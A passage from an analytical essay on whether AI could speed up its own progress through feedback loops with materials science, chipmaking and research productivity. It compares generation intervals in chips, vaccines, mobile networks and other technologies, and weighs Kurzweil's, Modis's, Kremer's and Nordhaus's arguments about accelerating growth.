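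Neither man could settle the matter by argument. Living cells don't settle it either, because they copy themselves without using the range of materials Drexler wanted. An experiment would have to show how many different reactions a machine can control by positioning molecules, and how reliably. Reliability matters because if an assembler has a billion atoms and puts one in a million in the wrong place, every copy contains about a thousand errors.

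The US National Research Council reached a similar conclusion in *A Matter of Size* (2006), its review of the American nanotechnology programme. It found that the speed, error rates and efficiency of such manufacturing "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding researchers who could link their theories to experiments.

Scientists have since built more of the parts. They could already move single atoms with a fine needle, which IBM researchers used in 1989 to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. They can fold DNA into chosen shapes, and in 2017 chemists at the University of Manchester made a molecular arm that could assemble any of four versions of a molecule on command. None of these devices can build a copy of itself. Most nanotechnology on sale is materials and particles, such as the coloured dots in television screens and the fatty droplets that carry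 RNA in vaccines.

AI might bring assemblers closer by designing proteins, which Drexler proposed in 1981 as a first step towards molecular machines. Nobody knows how much time this would save, because the feedback loop between AI and nanotechnology has not yet completed one cycle. Forecasts in which molecular factories double within days or weeks, such as Forethought's third stage of industrial growth, depend on an invention with no established design.

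### Materials proposed by AI

The search for new materials offers better evidence of what AI can do. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023) describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that proposes crystals that should not break down into other compounds. A slower physics calculation checks the proposals, and the results train the next version of the system. Over six rounds, the share of proposals that passed the check rose from less than 6% to more than 80%. GNoME produced 2.2 million candidates, including about 380,000 that the researchers considered the most stable.

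This loop is quick because it runs entirely on computers. The check doesn't show how to make a crystal or whether it has a use. Other scientists had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, but when the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri looked through the list in 2024, they found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once.

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, was meant to close the gap between predicting new materials and making them. It mixed and heated powders, examined the results with X-rays, and changed the recipe when one failed. Its developers reported in 2023 that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days, a claim that Singh and colleagues were still repeating in 2025.

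In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reanalysed the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that in about two thirds of the claimed successes, the software had probably mistaken a known compound for a new one. It assumed that each kind of atom had its own fixed place in the crystal, but in the known compounds different atoms share places at random. The robots worked quickly, but the test step was unreliable, and a system that learns from wrong results can get worse as it speeds up.

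MatterGen, a Microsoft system that designs crystals with chosen properties, was the subject of a similar dispute in 2025. Its developers made one of the materials it suggested and measured a stiffness within about 20% of the target. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that scientists had known the compound since 1972 and that it was in MatterGen's training data.

Two other projects from 2025 are more convincing because they measured something useful. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Ju Li's group used an AI-guided robotic laboratory to look for a cheaper fuel-cell catalyst. In three months it ran 3,500 tests on more than 900 chemical mixtures and found one that gives 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University shortened the test step. Its laboratory makes tiny semiconductor crystals in a continuous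 stream and measures them every half second, without waiting for each reaction to finish, so it collects at least ten times as much data.

Evidence that AI speeds up work across a whole materials company is weaker than it once appeared. A widely cited 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a student at MIT, claimed that AI had helped scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials, but MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data. More automated laboratories are planned, including one that Google DeepMind intended to open in Britain in 2026, with superconductors and semiconductors among its goals.

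### The return path through chips

Materials science and computing already help each other through chips. Engineers have kept improving the connections between transistors by replacing aluminium wiring with copper, and the transistors themselves by replacing an insulating layer of silicon dioxide with one based on hafnium. New light-sensitive coatings have helped lithography print finer patterns.

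But this loop is slow. Researchers were looking for a replacement for silicon dioxide by the mid-1990s, and Intel began selling processors with the hafnium layer in 2007. IBM worked on copper wiring from the 1980s and announced its first copper chips in 1997. Scientists made transistors from carbon nanotubes in 1998, but by 2025 no leading processor used them. A new material has to survive hundreds of manufacturing steps without contaminating the factory's machines, and it has to work in billions of transistors at once.

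AI mostly speeds up the initial search for new materials. If a new transistor material takes twelve years to reach a factory, and finding it takes the first two, instant discovery would still leave ten years, plus the months it takes to make the chips. Automated testing could save some of that time, but factories also have to buy and adjust new machines.

AI can improve an enzyme within a month and propose thousands of crystals in a day, but the benefits take about a decade to return to AI through materials and longer through neuroscience or embryo selection. In the earlier model of two technologies, suppose computing alone doubles every 16.6 months, a slower field such as materials science speeds it up weakly (b = 0.05), and the effects take ten years to go round the loop. Making computing's effect on materials science ten times stronger, from 0.5 to 5, shortens computing's doubling time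 by only about four days. Halving the delay to five years instead would shorten it by slightly more.

The delay depends on how much of the factory has to change. A new transistor material affects almost every later manufacturing step, but a better light-sensitive coating or polishing liquid may work in a factory's existing machines. These smaller improvements could reach chipmakers within a few years, so they may benefit AI long before a new kind of transistor does.

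## How fast past technologies moved from one generation to the next

Chipmakers took more than ten years to bring the hafnium layer into production, but Intel introduced a new manufacturing process about every two years during that time. It could do so because its engineers worked on several future processes at once. Few technologies have kept up such short intervals, and shorter ones have rarely lasted.

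### Intervals in five technologies

The dates below show when each generation first went on sale or entered service. The fighter dates are for the US Air Force.

| Technology | Generations | Years between them | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's chip processes | 65 nm 2005, 45 nm 2007, 32 nm 2009, 22 nm 2012, 14 nm 2014, 10 nm 2019, Intel 4 2023, 18A 2025 | 2, 2, 3, 2, 5, 4, 2 | steady, then longer, then partly recovered |
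| Mobile networks | 1G 1979, 2G 1991, 3G 2001, 4G 2009, 5G 2019 | 12, 10, 8, 10 | steady |
| Sony's PlayStation consoles | December 1994, March 2000, November 2006, November 2013, November 2020 | 5, 7, 7, 7 | longer, then steady |
| US fighter aircraft | F-86 1949, F-100 1954, F-4 1963, F-15 1976, F-22 2005 | 5, 9, 13, 29 | longer |
| Leading DNA sequencers | 1987, 1998, 2005, 2010, 2014, 2017, 2022 | 11, 7, 5, 4, 3, 5 | shorter, then longer |

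A new generation of mobile networks arrives about every ten years because companies and governments first have to agree on a technical standard and assign radio frequencies. Operators then have to install new equipment on their masts, and they want to earn back the cost of the old network before they pay for the next. Computers improved greatly between 1991 and 2019 but did little to speed up the negotiations.

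Console makers choose how long to wait between generations. They often sell a new console at little or no profit and earn the money back from games, so a longer generation can be more profitable. Sony also sells improved versions between generations. If the PlayStation 4 Pro of 2016 and the PlayStation 5 Pro of 2024 count as new generations, the last three intervals are three, four and four years. In AI, it is similarly unclear whether only a new base model counts as a new generation, or whether a release that trains an existing one further also counts.

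Fighters became more complicated and expensive, so air forces ordered fewer new designs. The US Air Force began planning the F-22 in 1981, 24 years before it entered service. Meanwhile, the Air Force upgraded the radar, weapons and software in older aircraft, and it was still buying a new version of the F-15 in the 2020s.

DNA sequencers are the only clear case in which the time between generations shortened. The machines benefited from better cameras, lasers and computers, and from American research grants meant to cut the price of sequencing a human genome to $1,000. But progress was fastest when generations were still about five years apart. American government figures show that the cost per genome fell from about $7 million in October 2007 to about $8,000 in October 2011, mainly because each machine read far more DNA at once.

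These five technologies are examples, not a random sample, but they show that better tools can improve each generation enormously while the time between generations stays about the same.

### Intel's two-year rhythm

Computers have helped to design their successors for decades, so chips offer the closest historical test of the feedback argument. Engineers drew the layout of Intel's first processor, which had 2,300 transistors, by hand in about 1970. By 2012 an Intel processor could have 1.4 billion transistors, too many to design without software that ran on earlier chips. Better computers made much larger designs possible but did not make new generations arrive sooner.

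Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year for ten years. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling interval to two years, as Computerworld recounts. This became the usual form of Moore's law.

From about 2006, Intel organised its work around that interval. It introduced a new manufacturing process one year, which it called a "tick", and a new processor design on the same process the next year, a "tock". Then the new processes began to arrive late. Intel had promised to start making 14-nanometre chips in late 2013, but they appeared in late 2014 (Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 10nm Cannonlake Chips Won't Arrive Until Second Half Of 2017*). In 2015 its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said the 22- and 14-nanometre processes had each taken about two and a half years, according to eWeek's *Intel Confirms Delay in 10nm Processors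 to 2017*.

The next process, 10 nanometres, went much worse. AnandTech reported that Intel had moved volume production from late 2016 to the second half of 2017, but large numbers of these chips did not reach customers until 2019. Intel was trying to fit about 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area before extreme ultraviolet lithography was ready, so it had to print the finest patterns in several passes with older machines. Each pass added steps and chances for error, and for a long time too few of the chips worked. Cutress (2016), in *Intel's 'Tick-Tock' Seemingly Dead, Becomes 'Process-Architecture-Optimization'*, explains that a new process is profitable only when the share of working chips is high enough.

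Intel responded by adding a third step, in which it improved an existing design on the same process. In its 2015 annual report, *Form 10-K*, Intel said it expected to use its 14- and 10-nanometre processes for longer while still releasing new products every year. Releases therefore stayed a year apart while the time between manufacturing generations grew, even though Intel's research spending rose from $10.6 billion in 2013 to $12.1 billion in 2015.

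Intel was partly to blame for the delay, since its rival TSMC overtook it during these years. But TSMC's intervals between processes also grew, from two years to three. It began volume production of its 7-nanometre process in 2018, 5-nanometre in 2020, 3-nanometre at the end of 2022 and 2-nanometre at the end of 2025.

Intel has since recovered some of its speed. Intel (2026) says its 18A process reached the market in 2025, two years after Intel 4, while *Did Intel just delay their 14A node by a year?*, a SemiWiki forum discussion, dates the first 18A products to 2026. The next process, 14A, should reach volume production in 2028, according to TrendForce. Even if Intel meets that date, the interval between its processes will only have returned to two to three years, with AI now helping its engineers.

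### Eighteen times the researchers

Doubling the density of chips every two years took more and more researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many as in the early 1970s. They roughly calculated the number of researchers by dividing companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

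Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in farming, medicine and other fields. Nintil mentions a follow-up study that found it outside the United States. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews further evidence that each improvement takes more research than the last.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips are more than 30 million times as dense, so the next doubling adds far more transistors than the first did and unsurprisingly takes more researchers. The objection is fair if progress means the number of transistors added. It matters less for the interval between generations, because a chip generation has traditionally meant a doubling, however many transistors that adds.

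Chips became about two million times as dense over roughly 21 doublings, and engineers could use each improvement. Companies still needed 18 times as many researchers just to keep the doubling time at two years, which is evidence against the idea that better technology automatically shortens its own development.

But the same figures look very different if chips can do the research themselves. An 18-fold rise in research over 21 doublings means each doubling took about 15% more research than the last. The table shows what this implies for three different workforces, assuming the first doubling takes two years and doubling the number of researchers always doubles the speed of research.

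| Doubling | Research needed | Years if the workforce stays the same | Years if it grows 15% per doubling | Years if it doubles with chip density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 2.3 | 2 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 1.32 | 2.6 | 2 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 1.51 | 3 | 2 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 1.73 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.22 |

The fourth column describes what happened until the 2010s. The last column describes Solomonoff's artificial scientists, whose numbers grow as computing gets cheaper. In that column, the intervals add up to less than five years, even though each doubling is harder than the one before. The returns parameter r is about 5 for these figures, far above 1, the threshold for a loop to accelerate.

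Denser chips made each engineer more productive but did not create new engineers, so the feedback loop behind Moore's law was incomplete. Its history therefore does not show that a loop run by AI researchers would fade. The last column also leaves out the time it takes to build factories and printing machines.

### Cost curves for many technologies

Chips improved unusually fast, but many technologies improve by a steady percentage each year. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) studied 53 technologies and found that costs tend to fall exponentially, at a different rate for each technology. It modeled each year's change as an average rate plus random variation. The cost of milk fell by about 2% a year over the 78 years of data in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), while the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a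 year from 1940 to 2012, according to *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015).

A constant percentage rate means a constant doubling time, so these curves don't support the idea that technologies normally speed up. But two rules fit the data about equally well. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, while under Wright's law it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles.

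Suppose a machine costs $100, and each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%. If total production doubles every three years, the machine costs $80 after three years, $64 after six and $51 after nine. These prices fit both a law in which cost falls with time and one in which it falls with total production, so nobody could tell from them which was responsible. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) also notes that both laws can be true.

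Béla Nagy and colleagues (2013) tested six such rules on 62 technologies. For various past dates, they used only earlier data to forecast later costs, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was "not far behind" (quoted in *Technological Parasitism*, 2019). The two laws performed similarly because production of most technologies had grown exponentially. A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, likewise found that the two laws' forecast errors were highly correlated.

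The difference between Wright's law and Moore's law would matter a great deal if robots greatly accelerated production. If total production of the $100 machine doubled after three years, then after another 18 months, then after another nine, Wright's law implies that the price would reach $51 in just over five years instead of nine. Under Moore's law, the faster production would not change how quickly the price fell. We can't tell from past data which law is right, because production has rarely accelerated that much for long.

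Some evidence also suggests that progress in information technology has sped up. In an earlier paper, *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy and other researchers examined six long records of data storage, transmission and computing, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. A shrinking doubling time fitted all six better than a constant one. The finding covers more than a century, during which engineers moved from mechanical devices to electronics, so it is compatible with a constant doubling time over the few decades of Moore's law.

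### How vaccine makers cut years to months

Before 2020, the fastest vaccine to develop was the mumps vaccine, which took about four years, and most vaccines took ten or more. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took eleven months.

| Step | Date in 2020 | Why it was quick |
|---|---|---|
| Design | two days in January | work on related viruses was already done |
| First batch for trials | 7 February | Moderna had already made other vaccines in the same way |
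| First human trial | began 16 March | it overlapped with animal tests |
| Second trial | began 29 May | it overlapped with the first |
| Third trial, with 30,000 people | began 27 July, first result 16 November | it overlapped with the second, and infections were common |
| Large-scale manufacture | began before the final results | governments paid for doses that might have been useless |
| Official review | application 30 November, authorisation 18 December | regulators had examined earlier data already |

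By January 2020, scientists had spent decades learning how to make RNA that the body tolerates and how to carry it into cells in droplets of fat. Research on MERS, a related disease, had shown them which viral protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape. Measuring development time from January 2020 leaves out all those years.

Governments and companies removed some waits. A company normally stops after each trial to study the results, raise money and decide whether to continue. The American government committed more than $10 billion to Covid-19 vaccines, which made it much less risky for companies to continue without pausing. Regulators also allowed emergency use before a full licence, which Moderna's vaccine did not receive until January 2022.

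Other steps still took time. Volunteers in the third trial received their two doses four weeks apart, and American regulators wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose. The first analysis also had to wait until 95 volunteers had fallen ill. Of those, 90 had received a placebo. If the virus had been a tenth as common, the same trial could have taken years.

Later versions of the Covid-19 vaccines arrived even faster. American regulators asked manufacturers on 30 June 2022 to target newer Omicron variants, and authorised the new vaccines on 31 August. The regulators relied on human trials of similar versions and animal tests of the new ones. A company that further trains an existing AI model can likewise reuse much of its earlier work, though the new version may behave in ways the old tests did not cover.

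The vaccines show that an interval can shrink roughly tenfold if people value speed enough. Most of the time was saved by overlapping trials and removing the waits between them. A company can't shorten the interval again in the same way, and the next vaccine still has to spend months in human trials. AI developers have already saved some time similarly, by preparing data, training and testing for several models at once.

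### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil claims that history as a whole has been speeding up because each stage of evolution or technology supplies tools that shorten the next. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* describes this "law of accelerating returns" as his central discovery about technological progress. From it, he expects AI with human abilities by 2029 and a singularity, a point beyond which change is too fast to follow, by 2045.

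Ray Kurzweil's best-known evidence for accelerating progress is a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The gaps between them shrink from billions of years to a few decades. He has estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every ten years. If so, milestones that came ten years apart would come five years apart a decade later, and two and a half years apart a decade after that. Even if this pattern held exactly, it would not produce runaway growth.

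The main problem is how people choose the milestones. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), asked whether such trends amount to playing "connect-the-dots" with an arbitrary selection. People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. Someone who chooses events from 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 years ago gets gaps of 700, 200, 70 and 20 years, which seem to shrink towards zero at about the present day. A scholar who chose events the same way in 1500 would have seen the gaps shrink towards zero at about 1500.

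*Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* similarly argues that Kurzweil seems to have picked favourable examples and ignored technologies that don't fit. Passenger aircraft are one such technology. Concorde entered service in 1976 and retired in 2003, and airliners in the 2020s fly no faster than those of the 1960s.

According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, the physicist Theodore Modis tried to reduce bias in the choice of milestones by combining those from thirteen sources, including himself. This reduces the influence of any one author's taste, but it can't remove a preference for recent events that all thirteen share.

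Modis drew nearly the opposite conclusion to Kurzweil's. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he criticised Kurzweil's book and described the movement around it as a cult. He mainly argues that exponential growth is always the early part of an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), he calculated that growth begins to look explosive no later than about 13% of the way to the ceiling, when the S-curve is already 13% below the exponential curve it first followed. Only about an eightfold increase would then remain before the ceiling, which fits the limit of roughly one order of magnitude in his *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*.

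The calculation is right for a single S-curve, but nobody knows where the ceiling for computing or AI is. Kurzweil also accepts that individual technologies level off. He argues that a new one then takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, so exponential growth can continue through a series of S-curves for much longer than through one.

Modis's and Kurzweil's predictions are hard to test. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis says that an exponential trend would have brought major milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. He expects the next one around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. A supporter of Kurzweil could answer that the smartphone, gene editing and the transformer all arrived between 2007 and 2017. Judging that answer requires choosing which events count as milestones, the same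 problem that undermines Kurzweil's chart.

### Population and economic growth

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) gives the acceleration of history a firmer basis because it uses population figures instead of chosen events. Kremer assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so a larger population invents more, and that for most of history technology limited how many people the land could feed. Together, these assumptions imply that the population's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, which gives a growth exponent p of 2. His more flexible estimates put p between about 1.9 and 2.4.

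According to Kremer, the world's population grew by less than 0.00073% a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then to the year 1, and by 2% a year in the 1960s. By his figures, the world had about 250 million people in 940. The next four doublings took roughly 630, 250, 110 and 44 years and brought the population to 4 billion in 1974. The doubling after that took 48 years, so the intervals had stopped shrinking.

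Kremer also compared regions that could not exchange inventions. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. His theory predicts that larger regions, which could hold more people, would advance faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. If size made no difference, the chance of this order would be 1 in 120. But five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals. Estimates of very early populations are also rough.

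The acceleration ended because people eventually had fewer children as they became richer, so better technology no longer produced proportionally more inventors. AI could restore this link, because a company that earns more can run more AI researchers. Kremer's history shows that such a feedback loop can accelerate for a very long time and then stop when one link changes.

Nordhaus, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, asked whether computers were bringing the modern economy close to a similar acceleration. He argued that this depends on how easily information can replace other inputs. If it can't replace them easily, growth is still limited by how fast the economy can produce food, energy and buildings, however cheap computing becomes. The same question of substitution arises for labour and chips in AI research.

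He proposed six tests for the supply side of the economy and applied them mostly to American data up to the early 2010s. He counted growth of more than 20% a year as a singularity.

| What should happen as a singularity approaches | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | ambiguous |
| Productivity growth accelerates | no |
| Owners of capital receive a rising share of income | yes, but at least a century away |
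| The amount of capital per unit of output rises faster and faster | no |
| Computers and software become a rising share of capital | yes, but more than a century away |
| Productivity speeds up outside information technology | no |

Nordhaus's tests in the published version of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) again suggested that the singularity is not near. They are good evidence that computers had not already started an economic explosion, but weaker evidence about one that begins inside a few AI companies, because national statistics would show it only after firms had widely adopted the new systems. The estimates that a singularity is a century or more away also assume that slow trends continue, whereas an AI that could replace most workers would break them. A sustained rise in productivity growth across many industries would still be one of the clearest signs that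 faster AI research was speeding up the rest of the economy.

### AI as software, chips or heavy industry

Forecasters can get almost any interval from history by choosing what to compare AI with. The best comparison depends on which part of an AI system has to change.

| Comparison | Past intervals | Features of AI that fit | Features that don't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | weeks for updates, three to six years for major versions | copies cost little, and developers can change a harness or fine-tune a model quickly | a new base model needs months of training on expensive chips |
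| Chips | two to five years | each generation needs more research, and some faults appear only at full scale | a new model doesn't need a new factory |
| Heavy industry | five to thirty years | larger models may need new data centres, power lines and chip factories | one data centre can train many models |

Software has the shortest intervals, but mainly for small changes. Google cut the time between versions of its Chrome browser from six weeks to four in 2021. Major versions of Microsoft Windows came out about three to six years apart from 2001 to 2021. New instructions and tools for an AI model resemble browser updates. If AI progress came mainly from such changes, intervals of weeks would be normal by the standards of software.

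A new base model is more like a new chip process than a new version of Chrome. The developer spends a great deal of money on one long training run and may find faults only near the end. OpenAI released its numbered GPT models 8 to 34 months apart, which is closer to Intel's pace than to Chrome's. But Intel had to refit factories for each new process, while an AI company can train its next model in the same data centre. New base models should therefore be able to come out more often than new chip processes, especially if AI does more of the research.

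Heavy industry becomes the better comparison when developers run out of computing power. Fighter aircraft are probably too pessimistic a guide, since the Air Force was their main customer and had little reason to replace them quickly. Chip factories are more relevant, and an advanced one in Arizona took about three years to build and start up. A company could train several generations of AI in its existing data centre in that time, but if the next generation needs more chips than the world can make, it will have to wait for a new factory.
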